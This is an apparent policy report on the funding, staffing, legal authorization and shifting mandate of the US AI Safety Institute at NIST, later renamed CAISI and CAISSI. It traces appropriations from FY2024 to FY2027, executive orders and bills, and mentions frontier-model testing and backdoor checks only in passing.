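# Budget, staffing and capacity constraints of the US AI Safety Institute

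## What the institute was asked to do, and with what

The US AI Safety Institute is a small office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the US Department of Commerce. It tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and writes guidance on how to build and use them safely. President Joe Biden's administration announced it in November 2023. President Donald Trump's administration has kept it and renamed it twice, first as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and then as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This report calls it "the institute" under all three names. Its list of tasks has grown a great deal since 2023. Its allocation is $10 million a year, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

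| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI |
| 1 November 2023 | The Commerce Department announces the US AI Safety Institute |
| October 2024 | A national security memorandum makes the institute the lead for voluntary testing of frontier models |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| 3 June 2025 | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renames the institute CAISI |
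| 23 July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan, with many further tasks |
| June 2026 | The White House replaces the October 2024 memorandum |
| Autumn 2026 | The institute becomes CAISSI |

### A measurement agency takes on AI

NIST's usual work is making measurements comparable. It calibrates instruments, sells materials with certified properties that laboratories use to check their equipment, keeps official time, and publishes technical standards that companies mostly follow by choice. It is not a regulator and cannot fine companies or keep products off the market. ABC News contrasts it with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, shares the data with the public and sets national safety standards. NIST can test AI models if the developer cooperates, and it can publish what it finds, but it cannot set standards that developers must meet.

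The government said it chose such an agency for its experience. In the Department of Commerce's founding announcement (2023), Gina Raimondo, then secretary, pointed to NIST's "long history of developing standards". NIST had also written the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Another, more practical reason was probably that in 2023 there was no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model was, so a regulator would have had little to enforce.

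Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), split the work along that line and gave NIST the measurement. NIST had 270 days, until late July 2024, to write a companion to its risk framework covering generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) and another to its guide on secure software development. It was also to start work on benchmarks for auditing harmful capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and to help make testing environments available. Its last large task was to develop procedures for red-teaming, which the order defined as structured testing to find flaws in an AI system, often by people acting as attackers.

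These procedures were meant mainly for "dual-use foundation models". The term covered general-purpose models that had at least tens of billions of parameters and could pose a serious risk to security or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks, or evading human control.

Biden told the commerce secretary to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to make developers report their training plans, how they protected their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and their red-team results. Until the department set its own threshold, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Once NIST had published its red-teaming guidance, companies would have to report results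 from tests that followed it. This would have given NIST's guidance some force, but only through a power that the secretary held and that a later president could withdraw.

The department set up the institute to do its share of this work, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, which announced the first director. The founding announcement asked the institute to develop standards for testing models, for their safety and security, and for distinguishing AI-generated content from authentic content. It was also to provide testing environments for outside researchers and work with the UK's new institute. The plan relied on outsiders from the start. NIST (2023) called a consortium of companies, universities and civil society groups a "core element" of the institute, and a year later the Department of Commerce counted about 280 members.

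The institute's strategy followed in May 2024. NIST summarized it as resting on two propositions, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The second proposition committed a very small body to doing research as well as running tests, which explains much of what came later. The strategy also included a plan to convene the institute's foreign counterparts before the end of the year in San Francisco, where the institute had already established a presence.

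### The memorandum of October 2024

A national security memorandum from the White House (2024), issued a year after the institute's founding, gave the fullest statement of its testing job. The memorandum made the institute the government's main point of contact with private AI developers and directed the Commerce Department to build "an enduring capability" for voluntary, unclassified testing of frontier models before their release. If companies cooperated, the institute was to test at least two such models within 180 days. It would assess whether the models could aid cyberattacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts on their own, or automate the development of other models able to do these things.

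Testing two models was only part of what the institute had to do in those 180 days. It also had to produce guidance for developers on measuring these capabilities, preventing misuse (including the use of models to harass or impersonate people), checking whether safeguards worked, and managing risk from development through release, as well as benchmarks for science, mathematics, coding and general reasoning. After 270 days, and every year from then on, the president was to receive a report on the test results and whether the methods were adequate. If any agency concluded that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute was to tell the developer.

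Two other agencies were to build classified tests, the National Security Agency for offensive cyber capabilities and the Department of Energy for nuclear and radiological ones. Both had to share their results with the institute within 30 days of finishing, so the institute was to collect other agencies' results as well as run its own tests. It was not responsible for judging whether the government should use a given system for national security purposes.

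The institute had a head start on the testing because it had already signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to evaluate their models, as the trade news site FedScoop noted at the time. But the 180 days ran out in April 2025, under a different president. The memorandum also illustrates a recurring difficulty for the institute, which is that a president can assign it work but needs Congress to fund it.

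### What it takes to test a frontier model

Evaluators can buy access to a released model like any customer, but they have needed the developer's consent to test an unreleased one. Testing before release is more valuable because the developer can still change the model or delay its release. Even the executive order on AI and cybersecurity that Trump signed in June 2026 did not compel companies to share information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

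Next, someone has to turn each concern into a task that can be scored. To test whether a model could help an attacker, for example, they might give it programs with known flaws to find and exploit. In biology, the person writing the task must know which steps in making a pathogen stop people, and whether the model's answer would get them past those steps. Few people know this and also understand language models. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that estimated the cost of the institute's work in 2026, expects much of the weapons expertise to come from partners such as the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security. It also expects a finished set of tests to last many years before needing a major update, so that engineers could move on to running them. That seems optimistic, because models have outgrown many tests within a year or two.

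Testing a model is hard partly because its performance depends heavily on its scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools, keep notes and work through a long job in steps. A capable model can look harmless with poor scaffolding, so evaluators try many setups to find the most it can do, and each attempt uses computing time. Sometimes they also need to alter the model. The 2024 memorandum told the Department of Energy to test models both as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose. An ordinary customer's account may not allow fine-tuning.

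Then people have to read the output. IFP describes evaluators reading hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to learn whether it solved a problem by trying every possibility, or failed only because the question was flawed. Without this reading, a score can overstate or understate the model's ability. Software, including other AI models, can sort the transcripts, but someone with the right knowledge still has to interpret doubtful cases.

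Some questions also require classified information, such as what intelligence agencies know about foreign AI projects and some of what the government knows about weapons. Staff who work with this material need security clearances and approved rooms and computers. The institute's own testing was unclassified, but the 2024 memorandum gave it a part in planning classified chemical and biological tests. Testers without access to the threat information have to rely on colleagues elsewhere who have it.

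A test before release has to fit the developer's schedule, and the Department of Energy was to finish its first nuclear evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model. An institute cannot recruit a biologist or obtain a security clearance in that time, so it must have these staff in place before the model arrives.

Most of the money would also go to staff. IFP's cost model sets computing at 8 per cent of the bill for staff and overheads, and outside contracts and grants at 10 per cent. On any similar budget, a funding shortfall would mainly mean fewer staff. These are planning assumptions, and an evaluator that ran many long tests of autonomous agents could well spend a larger share on computing.

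### The mandate after January 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office, as a note in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* confirms. This removed the basis for the companies' reporting duty and the document the institute was created to serve. An order printed in the Federal Register (2025) at the end of that month required the president's advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order and to write an action plan for AI. But the October 2024 memorandum formally remained in force until June 2026, when Trump rescinded and replaced it, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). By then the administration had issued its own task lists.

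The first came when the institute was renamed. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the secretary complained of "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security", but gave the institute much of the work it already had. It would remain industry's main contact in government, sign voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations, and help write voluntary standards. FedScoop judged its primary role "more or less the same".

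That seems right for the testing of American models, although its scope narrowed. Lutnick wanted a focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and his list did not include the civil rights and privacy concerns of the 2024 memorandum. The rest of the job changed more. The institute was now to compare American and adversary systems, track the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition, and search adversaries' models for backdoors (hidden means of access or control) and covert influence. It had set out to align its work with similar institutes abroad, but now it was to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

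Seven weeks later the White House added far more. The text of its plan, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI policy documents, has about sixteen separate recommendations that involve the institute by name. It leads on three of them:

- evaluating frontier systems for national security risks, together with their developers
- assessing adversaries' AI for vulnerabilities and malign influence, in critical infrastructure and across the economy
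- testing Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points

The institute also hosts meetings at least twice a year, at which agencies and researchers compare evaluation methods. In most of its other tasks, it assists a larger body. It works with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency on how models function inside and how to control them, with the Department of Homeland Security on a centre for sharing AI threat information, and with the intelligence agencies on foreign AI projects and a standard for AI assurance. The tasks also include writing security standards for data centres, writing guidelines for agencies that run their own evaluations, and preparing for AI incidents. The plan also tells the institute, along with other agencies, to give priority to recruiting leading AI researchers.

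Even an assisting role takes staff time, because someone must attend the meetings and read the drafts. IFP concluded that a minimal version of the institute would be unable to take part in the defence research programme and could do very little for the threat-sharing centre. It also pointed out that the plan's recommendations are not binding. The institute could leave some of these tasks undone without breaking any law, and with a small staff it would have to choose which.

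The third name came from a change in vocabulary across the government. At the end of September 2026, Trump said he would officially rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence" and, in the same remarks, backed industry self-regulation (IANS, *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). By 30 September, NIST's general page on AI, which dates from 2017, had the new title *Super intelligence*. Federal agencies adopted the term, although some experts consider it more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, 2026).

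### What counts as capacity

Capacity here means the resources and powers the institute can bring to these tasks. Money is the most visible part. Another is legal standing, which covers whether a law establishes the institute and whether it can require anything of anyone. The other parts are people with the right skills and enough job security to stay, help from companies and other outsiders, and premises, including laboratories, secure rooms and computing.

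Willingness and independence are separate from capacity. An administration may be able to test a model but choose not to, or may test it and withhold the result. Independence is the institute's freedom to reach and publish findings that its superiors or the companies dislike. A larger appropriation provides neither willingness nor independence, and both can conflict with capacity. In November 2026 ABC News reported, citing two unnamed former officials, that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the institute's findings would be softened to suit the industry, while others thought that closeness to the president might bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

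The same story reported that the institute had stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress had begun asking why. A shortage of evaluators could explain this, but so could an instruction from above or a developer's objection. Missing reports are therefore weak evidence of a lack of capacity unless budgets, staff numbers or accounts from people who worked there also indicate one.

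## The yearly budget and the fights over it

Congress has allowed the institute about $10 million a year since FY2024, and has never set the amount before the fiscal year began. Presidents have twice proposed a large increase for AI work at NIST. Congress let Biden's FY2025 proposal lapse and, as of early December 2026, had not decided on Trump's FY2027 proposal.

### How Congress sets the figure

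An appropriation is a law that lets an agency spend a stated sum, usually for one fiscal year. FY2026, for example, ran from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026. If Congress has not passed the year's appropriations by the time the fiscal year starts, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running at about the previous year's level and generally bars them from starting anything new. An office with steady work can manage under these limits for some months, but one that is trying to grow has to delay its new posts.

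NIST funds its laboratories and the institute from an account called Scientific and Technical Research and Services (STRS). The FY2026 law, printed in the Congressional Record as *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), put $1.249 billion into this account. Its paragraph on STRS does not mention the institute.

The institute's share appears only in the explanatory statement, which tells agencies how the appropriations committees want the money divided. The law gave this statement the same standing as one from a House-Senate conference committee. In practice, an agency follows such a statement largely because the people who wrote it will also write the agency's next budget. In the same account, the law itself required NIST to spend $405 million on local projects, in the exact amounts the statement lists, but it included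 no similar requirement for the institute.

The statement's wording further weakens the institute's claim. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes it as providing "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement work, and "up to $10,000,000" for the institute. NIST therefore had to spend at least $55 million on AI, but the statement set no minimum for the institute. NIST could have spent $2 million on the institute and the other $53 million on AI research elsewhere in its laboratories and still followed the statement.

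People often leave out the words "up to" when they cite the $10 million figure. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) kept them, but the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) described $10 million as "allocated" to the institute, as if the sum were guaranteed.

| Fiscal year | Administration's request | Congress's decision on the institute | Money for NIST's laboratories |
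|---|---|---|---|
| FY2024 | None, as the institute did not yet exist | Up to $10 million | $857.2 million |
| FY2025 | A rise of $47.7 million for all of NIST's AI work | No new figure: a full-year continuing resolution | $857.2 million |
| FY2026 | No increases anywhere in NIST, and a $150 million cut to STRS programmes | Up to $10 million, within at least $55 million for NIST's AI work | $843.9 million |
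| FY2027 | $27 million for the institute | Undecided: a stopgap runs to 11 December 2026 | Undecided: $729.2 million in the request, $725.4 million in the House bill |

The laboratory figures are for STRS and exclude earmarks, which fund local projects that individual members of Congress request. Earmarked money passes through NIST's accounts to universities and other outside bodies. It makes NIST's total budget vary widely from year to year but has little bearing on what its laboratories can spend.

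### FY2024: ten million dollars from a shrinking budget

Congress passed the FY2024 appropriations law in March 2024, more than five months into the fiscal year and four months after the Commerce Department announced the institute. The law's explanatory statement allowed up to $10 million for the institute. NIST's total budget fell that year from about $1.63 billion to $1.46 billion, a cut of just over 10 per cent.

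That figure overstates the damage to research, because the drop was in the construction account. Excluding earmarks, laboratory funding fell by about $33 million, or a little under 4 per cent. But the institute had to be funded from this smaller sum, so its first appropriation was in effect permission to take up to $10 million from other NIST research. That may be why Congress left the amount to NIST.

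### The Technology Modernization Fund

In July 2024 the institute won another $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which the General Services Administration (GSA) runs to finance technology projects across the government. Agencies apply to the fund's board with a plan for a particular project, usually receive the money in instalments as they meet agreed milestones, and often have to repay some of it. Such an award can help a new office buy equipment and build systems, but the office cannot rely on it to pay salaries the following year.

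The money probably reached NIST in two transfers from GSA. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) lists one of $5.7 million for "IT modernization" in FY2024, and NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists another of $4.3 million in FY2025. Neither document names the fund, but the transfers total exactly $10 million. NIST recorded no transfers out of STRS for FY2025 and planned none for the following two years, which suggests that it did not have to repay the award from its laboratory money, at least not soon.

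The award also explains an estimate that the institute's budget was $15 million a year. Two years at $10 million, plus the one-time $10 million from the fund, make $30 million. Counted by transfer date, the institute had up to $15.7 million in FY2024 and $14.3 million in FY2025. The estimate is a fair average for those two years, although it measures money received, not money spent. The first instalment arrived so late in FY2024 that NIST listed all of it as unspent at year's end.

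The estimate is too high for later years. NIST expected no more money from GSA in FY2026, so although Congress kept its funding flat at $10 million, the institute's new funding fell by 30 per cent on these figures. This was the first budget year after the AI Action Plan gave the institute more tasks. Money left over from the fund may have partly offset the drop.

### FY2025: a request that Congress never took up

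Biden's FY2025 budget came out in the same month as the FY2024 law. In its *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* (2024), NIST asked for $47.7 million more and 44 new positions for AI research, testing and standards. The increase was for all of NIST's AI work, including the institute's. The only other new item for the laboratories was $13.9 million for quantum technology.

NIST's quantum request included 41 new positions, almost as many as its AI request, for less than a third of the money. That works out to about $340,000 per quantum position and nearly $1.1 million per AI position. Salaries cannot explain such a gap, so most of the AI money must have been for other things, such as computing, equipment, contracts and grants.

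In 2024 a coalition of companies, universities and advocacy groups urged the appropriations committees to grant the full $47.7 million. It was unusual for companies to ask Congress to fund the office that would test their products, but the office had no power over them, and many of them wanted common tests and standards.

The campaign failed because Congress passed no regular appropriations bills for FY2025. The request for more AI testing money lapsed with the bill that would have included it, without Congress having to vote against it. After a series of stopgaps, Congress passed a continuing resolution in March 2025 for the rest of the fiscal year. It held most accounts at their FY2024 levels, and its reductions to NIST's part of the budget came from removing earmarks, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). NIST's laboratories received $857.2 million, the same as the year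 before.

It is less clear that a lack of money held back NIST's AI work in FY2025. NIST's FY2027 submission put its AI budget for that year at $51.0 million, but NIST committed only $38.2 million before the year ended. It had 81 AI positions and the equivalent of 67 full-time staff. At the salaries and benefits NIST now uses for new AI posts, that shortfall of 14 would account for roughly $3 million of the $12.8 million left uncommitted. The rest must be mostly contracts, grants and purchases that NIST did not make in time.

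The likely causes of the underspending are the change of administration in January 2025, the accompanying hiring freeze, and a budget that Congress did not settle until March. NIST kept the unspent money because STRS funds do not expire, and it planned to spend $70.0 million on AI in FY2026, using $56.0 million in new funds and the balance it had carried over. These tables do not separate the institute from NIST's other AI groups, so the institute may have spent its whole share. Still, NIST's AI programme could not spend a quarter of its budget, so the size of its appropriation was not its only problem.

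### FY2026: a proposed cut, and a misunderstood $55 million

Trump's first full budget, for FY2026, proposed $831.9 million for NIST, about $628 million less than in FY2024. Much of the reduction came from earmarks and a programme that helps small manufacturers, but NIST also planned to cut STRS programmes by $150 million and its laboratories by 556 positions. It listed AI among the priorities for the remaining money but requested no increases. NIST submitted the budget in June 2025, the same month Lutnick renamed the institute and expanded its duties, and the AI Action Plan followed in July. The administration had therefore asked the institute to do much more without asking Congress for more money.

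Congress rejected the cut. After what Federal Budget IQ called a record-breaking government shutdown, the committees agreed on a bill that passed the House 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15. Trump signed it on 23 January 2026, nearly four months into the fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. The Senate Appropriations Committee described the bill as a defeat for the administration's plan and a $1.847 billion investment in NIST.

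NIST's own researchers got little of that. Earmarks made up $663 million of the total, more than a third. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two of the agency's budget and planning officials, showed laboratory funding falling by $13.3 million to $843.9 million. The officials planned to protect funding for AI and a few other priorities and spread the cut across NIST's remaining fields.

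The institute was again to have up to $10 million. The statement also gives a minimum of $55 million for all of NIST's AI research and measurement, which includes the institute and groups in other NIST laboratories that were working on AI before the institute existed. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* (Cummings, 2026) wrongly states that the institute had "just received its largest funding allocation in history: $55 million", when its portion is less than a fifth of that amount.

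NIST's later figures confirm this reading. The agency recorded $56.0 million for AI in FY2026 and gave the institute's existing base as $11 million of its AI budget, which leaves about $45 million for other AI work. The institute's base was $1 million above the committees' $10 million ceiling, and the AI budget as a whole was $1 million above its minimum. NIST may have added the extra million and spent it on the institute, but it has not explained the difference. Either way, NIST does not seem to have used the words "up to" to give the institute less.

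### FY2027: a request for $27 million

In 2026 the administration changed course and asked Congress for more money for the institute. AI was the only item in the NIST budget for which the agency sought an increase, and all of it was for the institute. The proposal would cut NIST's total again, to $853.9 million, and its laboratories would lose $114.7 million. Quantum research would shrink by 32 per cent, and biotechnology, whose scientists could help the institute judge biological risks, by 35 per cent.

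Official documents give two figures for the new total. In its submission to Congress, NIST asked for $16 million on top of a base of $11 million, for a total of $27 million. In slides from June 2026, Gates and Szakal showed the institute's budget rising by $17 million, from $11 million to $28 million.

The difference almost certainly comes from an adjustment for inflation. NIST requested $73.0 million for all its AI work, $17.0 million more than Congress had provided for FY2026. But NIST calculates a programme increase after adding expected growth in pay, health insurance and other costs to the base. This raised the AI base from $56.0 million to $56.9 million, leaving a programme increase of $16.1 million. The June slides seem to have credited the institute with the inflation adjustment for NIST's entire AI programme. The $27 million figure is better because it comes from the formal request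 and counts only the money that NIST assigned to the institute.

About $11 million of the increase was for rapid testing of American and foreign systems to find out what they can do, where they are vulnerable and whether they threaten national security. The other $5 million was for research and for publishing evaluations of frontier models, partly to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values". NIST wanted 34 new positions, most of them for scientists and engineers, including two senior specialists in offensive cyber work.

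NIST expected to fill the 34 posts gradually, so only $5.1 million of the new money would go to pay and benefits in the first year. Even a full year's pay for all 34 people would come to less than half of the increase. Another $5.7 million would go to contracts and other outside services, and $1.8 million to equipment. In IFP's cost model, by contrast, computing and outside contracts are small additions to staff costs. Some of the difference may come from what NIST and IFP each count as overheads, but NIST was evidently planning to buy much of its testing capacity from others.

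NIST also told Congress that, with the increase, the institute would publish 8 reports on rapid tests and evaluations of frontier systems in 2027, rising to 12 a year from 2029. Without it, the institute would publish 4, rising to 5. This is the closest thing to an official statement that money limits the institute's output, though NIST has an obvious interest in making that case. The number of reports is also a crude measure of output, because a report might cover one model or several, and much of the institute's work doesn't lead to a report. Each additional report in 2027 would cost about $4 million, though that cost would fall as the new staff settled in.

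The request had support in both the executive branch and Congress. FedScoop reported that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, supported giving the institute more resources. In their April 2026 letter, the House members asked appropriators to increase funding for NIST's AI work above FY2026 levels. The House was also considering a bill to write the institute into law, but such a bill can only authorize spending, not provide the money.

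The appropriations committees gave NIST's laboratories less than this support might suggest. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill on 13 May 2026 by 32 votes to 28, according to fedbudgetguy's newsletter page *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*. The bill provided $1.3 billion for NIST, far more than the administration wanted, but the extra money was for small manufacturers and earmarks. The laboratories received $725.4 million, $3.8 million less than the administration had requested. If this figure became law, NIST could give the institute its full increase only by cutting other research more than the administration had proposed.

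The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not release its bill text until 12 November, six weeks into the new fiscal year. The bill, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), was a draft that the committee could still amend. The committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and includes AI among the fields it would support. It gives no figure for the institute, whose share Congress normally sets in the explanatory statement. Even if the Senate proposed a figure, the two chambers would still have to agree on a final one.

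The institute has been funded by a continuing resolution that expires on 11 December 2026. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes the funding levels and protective wording in the bills as unsettled. The foundation, which campaigns for research funding, also warns that without stronger wording the administration could delay or redirect money that Congress has approved. The institute is especially exposed because its funding is worded as "up to" a set amount, which a delay would not violate.

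Congress could pass another stopgap funding bill in December, or one for the whole year as it did for FY2025. Either would probably keep the institute's funding near $10 million, and a full-year stopgap could leave the 34 positions unfunded until at least October 2027.

### Money that officials can move without Congress

The award from the Technology Modernization Fund raised the institute's funding for FY2024 and FY2025 from $20 million to $30 million without a congressional vote on the institute. Officials have at least three other ways to fund it.

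NIST could shift funds within its STRS account. The law gives it most of the account as a lump sum, and it ended FY2025 with $81 million of that account uncommitted, about eight times the institute's yearly allocation. But NIST had plans for that money, so a larger institute would have meant less for something else. According to Federal Budget IQ, agencies also need prior approval from the appropriations committees to cut or redirect money for any activity listed in the explanatory statement, and had to submit all such requests for FY2026 by July. The $10 million ceiling would make a large transfer to the institute hard to defend without that approval, though the extra million in NIST's base suggests that a small transfer causes no trouble.

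NIST could achieve some of the same effect without moving any money by having its other AI groups, which have about four times the institute's budget, take on more of the institute's tasks. Much of the work on guidelines and standards would suit them well, but they would have to drop projects of their own, and few of them do the kind of security testing the institute was set up for.

The Commerce Department also has a Non-Recurring Expenses Fund, which collects leftover money from expired appropriations. The department can use it for technology systems and facilities, so it could help pay for computers or secure rooms. It is a poor source for salaries, which recur every year. STRS money does not expire, so none of it goes into the fund.

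The institute could charge other agencies for evaluations. Federal agencies often buy services from one another, and NIST already does paid work through its Working Capital Fund. A defence or intelligence agency that wanted to know whether a model was safe to use might pay for a test, since the price would be tiny relative to its budget. But the institute would need evaluators before it could sell their time, and the paying agency would choose the questions. If the institute depended on such contracts, it might test many systems that agencies wanted to buy but few of the unreleased models that most concerned its founders.

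## What it meant to have no law behind it

Congress has funded the institute since FY2024 but has never passed a law establishing it. Congress usually establishes a body or programme through an authorization, which sets its duties and often suggests how much it should receive each year. Only an appropriation provides money, and it can fund an office that no authorization mentions.

The executive branch created the institute, and Congress has not formally authorized it, as FedScoop noted. The Commerce Department could give a new office some of NIST's work on the robustness and safety of AI without a new law, because NIST's own statute already covers that work.

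A law would not have guaranteed funding. The *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would have required NIST to set up a centre "subject to the availability of appropriations". If Congress had passed the bill without funding the centre, it would have existed in law but had no money to operate.

### Why a statute might steady the budget

The argument that a statute would bring steadier funding depends partly on the premise that appropriators favour bodies authorized by law. House rules let members object to spending that no law authorizes, although the House often waives those rules. An authorized amount also gives a programme's supporters a figure to cite when the appropriations committees divide up the money.

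This premise is weak in the institute's case. Its money is part of the account for NIST's laboratories, which have had a statute for more than a century, so an objection of that kind would be unlikely to succeed. The statute has not protected the laboratories from cuts either. Congress reduced their funding in FY2026, and the House bill for FY2027 would reduce it much further.

The other premise is that people and companies commit more readily to an office that a president or secretary cannot close by order. A researcher considering leaving a well-paid job would want to know that the office will still exist in two years, and so would a company that has to fit government tests into its release schedule. With better staff and more cooperation, the institute would produce more useful work, and Congress would presumably be more willing to fund it.

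That is plausible, but OpenAI and Anthropic both signed testing agreements in 2024 with an institute that had no statute. A more specific benefit of a law is that it could protect the information companies share. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text of a later bill, would prevent the public from obtaining a company's information through a records request and bar the institute from publishing it without the company's consent. It would also bar federal, state and local governments from using the information to regulate the company's related activities. The institute cannot bind state governments by contract, so that kind of protection has to come from Congress.

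### What happened without one

Trump revoked the institute's founding order in January 2025, but the institute survived the change of administration with a new name and mission, as MeriTalk reported. This suggests that it did not depend on the order. Its allocation did not fall, even though the administration had proposed deep cuts to NIST for FY2026.

So the institute does not seem to have lost existing funding because it lacked a statute. Three years is a short record, though, and FY2025 is weak evidence because that year's stopgap froze most budgets, whatever their legal basis. A statute might also have helped the institute grow. The closest evidence on that is the FY2027 request, in which the administration sought an increase to $27 million even though the office still had no statute. Congress has not yet agreed to the increase.

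The lack of a law behind the institute affected its work more than its budget. In June 2025 Lutnick changed its name and priorities in a single statement, without a vote in Congress. If a law had set out the institute's duties, a commerce secretary could still have neglected some of them but not formally abolished them.

### The bills of 2024

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the 2024 House bill, H.R. 9497, on 9 September. Its other sponsors included the chairman of the House Science Committee, Frank Lucas, and the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren. The committee approved the bill two days later. The bill called the new body the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, dropping "safety" from the name but keeping it among the duties. It authorized $10 million for FY2025 and nothing for later years, although the law would have lasted six years.

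The bill would therefore have put the existing budget into law for one year. Its other provisions might have made more difference. They included a legal basis for the consortium of outside organisations, a yearly report to Congress on the centre's budget and goals, and ways for staff and outsiders to report breaches of scientific integrity anonymously. The bill would also have extended from 2027 to 2029 NIST's authority to hire critical experts outside the normal process, according to the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024).

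Companies and advocacy groups backed the bill. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists eleven endorsements, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Cohere and Scale AI as well as Carnegie Mellon University, a technology trade association and groups such as the Center for AI Policy. A week after the committee vote, The App Association (2024), which represents small software firms, wrote in support of giving NIST "the necessary resources". The bill placed few demands on these companies, since it created no regulatory powers, required no one to share data, and barred governments from using what companies did share to regulate them.

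The Senate had its own bill, S. 4178. Neither bill became law, probably mainly because time ran out. The Congressional Budget Office took from 11 September to 18 December to deliver its estimate for the House bill. The copy of S. 4178 printed after committee approval (U.S. Senate, 2024) is dated 19 December. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) bill tracker *AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists no action on the House bill after September.

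Congressional leaders can usually find time for a small bipartisan bill if they want it enough. After Trump won the November election, some Republicans may have preferred to let the new administration decide what to do with an office created under Biden.

### Four proposals in 2026

Members of Congress tried again in 2026 with at least four proposals. Two Republicans and two Democrats proposed the first, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). In April, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, put forward the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), a package of AI measures he had prepared with Obernolte. Obernolte led both June proposals. One was the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft he wrote with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The other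 was the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), or H.R. 9363, a bill about the institute alone.

| Proposal | Money authorized for the institute | When its legal basis would expire | Last recorded step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Advancement and Reliability Act (House, September 2024) | $10 million for FY2025 | After six years | Committee approval, then lapsed |
| Future of AI Innovation Act (Senate, February 2026) | No sum in the section on the institute | No end date in that section | Introduced and sent to committee |
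| American Leadership in AI Act (House, April 2026) | $10 million for FY2027 | After six years | Introduced and sent to committee |
| Great American AI Act (House, June 2026) | $100 million a year for FY2027 to FY2029 | After three years | Draft released for comment |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (House, June 2026) | $20 million a year for FY2027 to FY2032 | After five years | Committee approval |

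The Senate bill comes closest to making the institute permanent. It would add the institute to NIST's statute and give it seventeen functions, from testing evaluation methods to listing the occupations that most need AI training. But it would leave its funding entirely to appropriators. Lieu's package repeats much of the 2024 House bill, including the $10 million for one year. PYMNTS (2026) described the package as something of a placeholder until the next Congress, because several House committees would have to approve their parts of it and few working days remained.

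### The committee bill and its missing $80 million

The House Science Committee says it took up H.R. 9363 on 25 June 2026 and approved it 29 to 0. The bill would keep the institute inside NIST and give it no regulatory power. It would let the institute run both classified and unclassified tests under voluntary agreements with developers. The commerce secretary could also study how much funding the institute should have and whether to move it elsewhere in the department or make it a separate agency.

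The bill would authorize $20 million a year, twice the institute's current allocation but $7 million less than the administration had requested for FY2027. An authorization can therefore make it harder for a growing office to get more funding. Appropriators who wanted to cut the request could cite the lower figure that Congress's own experts had settled on, and members could object under House rules to anything above it.

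Obernolte thought the $20 million in his own bill was too little for the institute's many responsibilities. He offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million a year, then withdrew it, explaining that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required", according to Roll Call. He expected a better estimate by the time the bill was ready for the House floor. In January, he had said the institute probably needed close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

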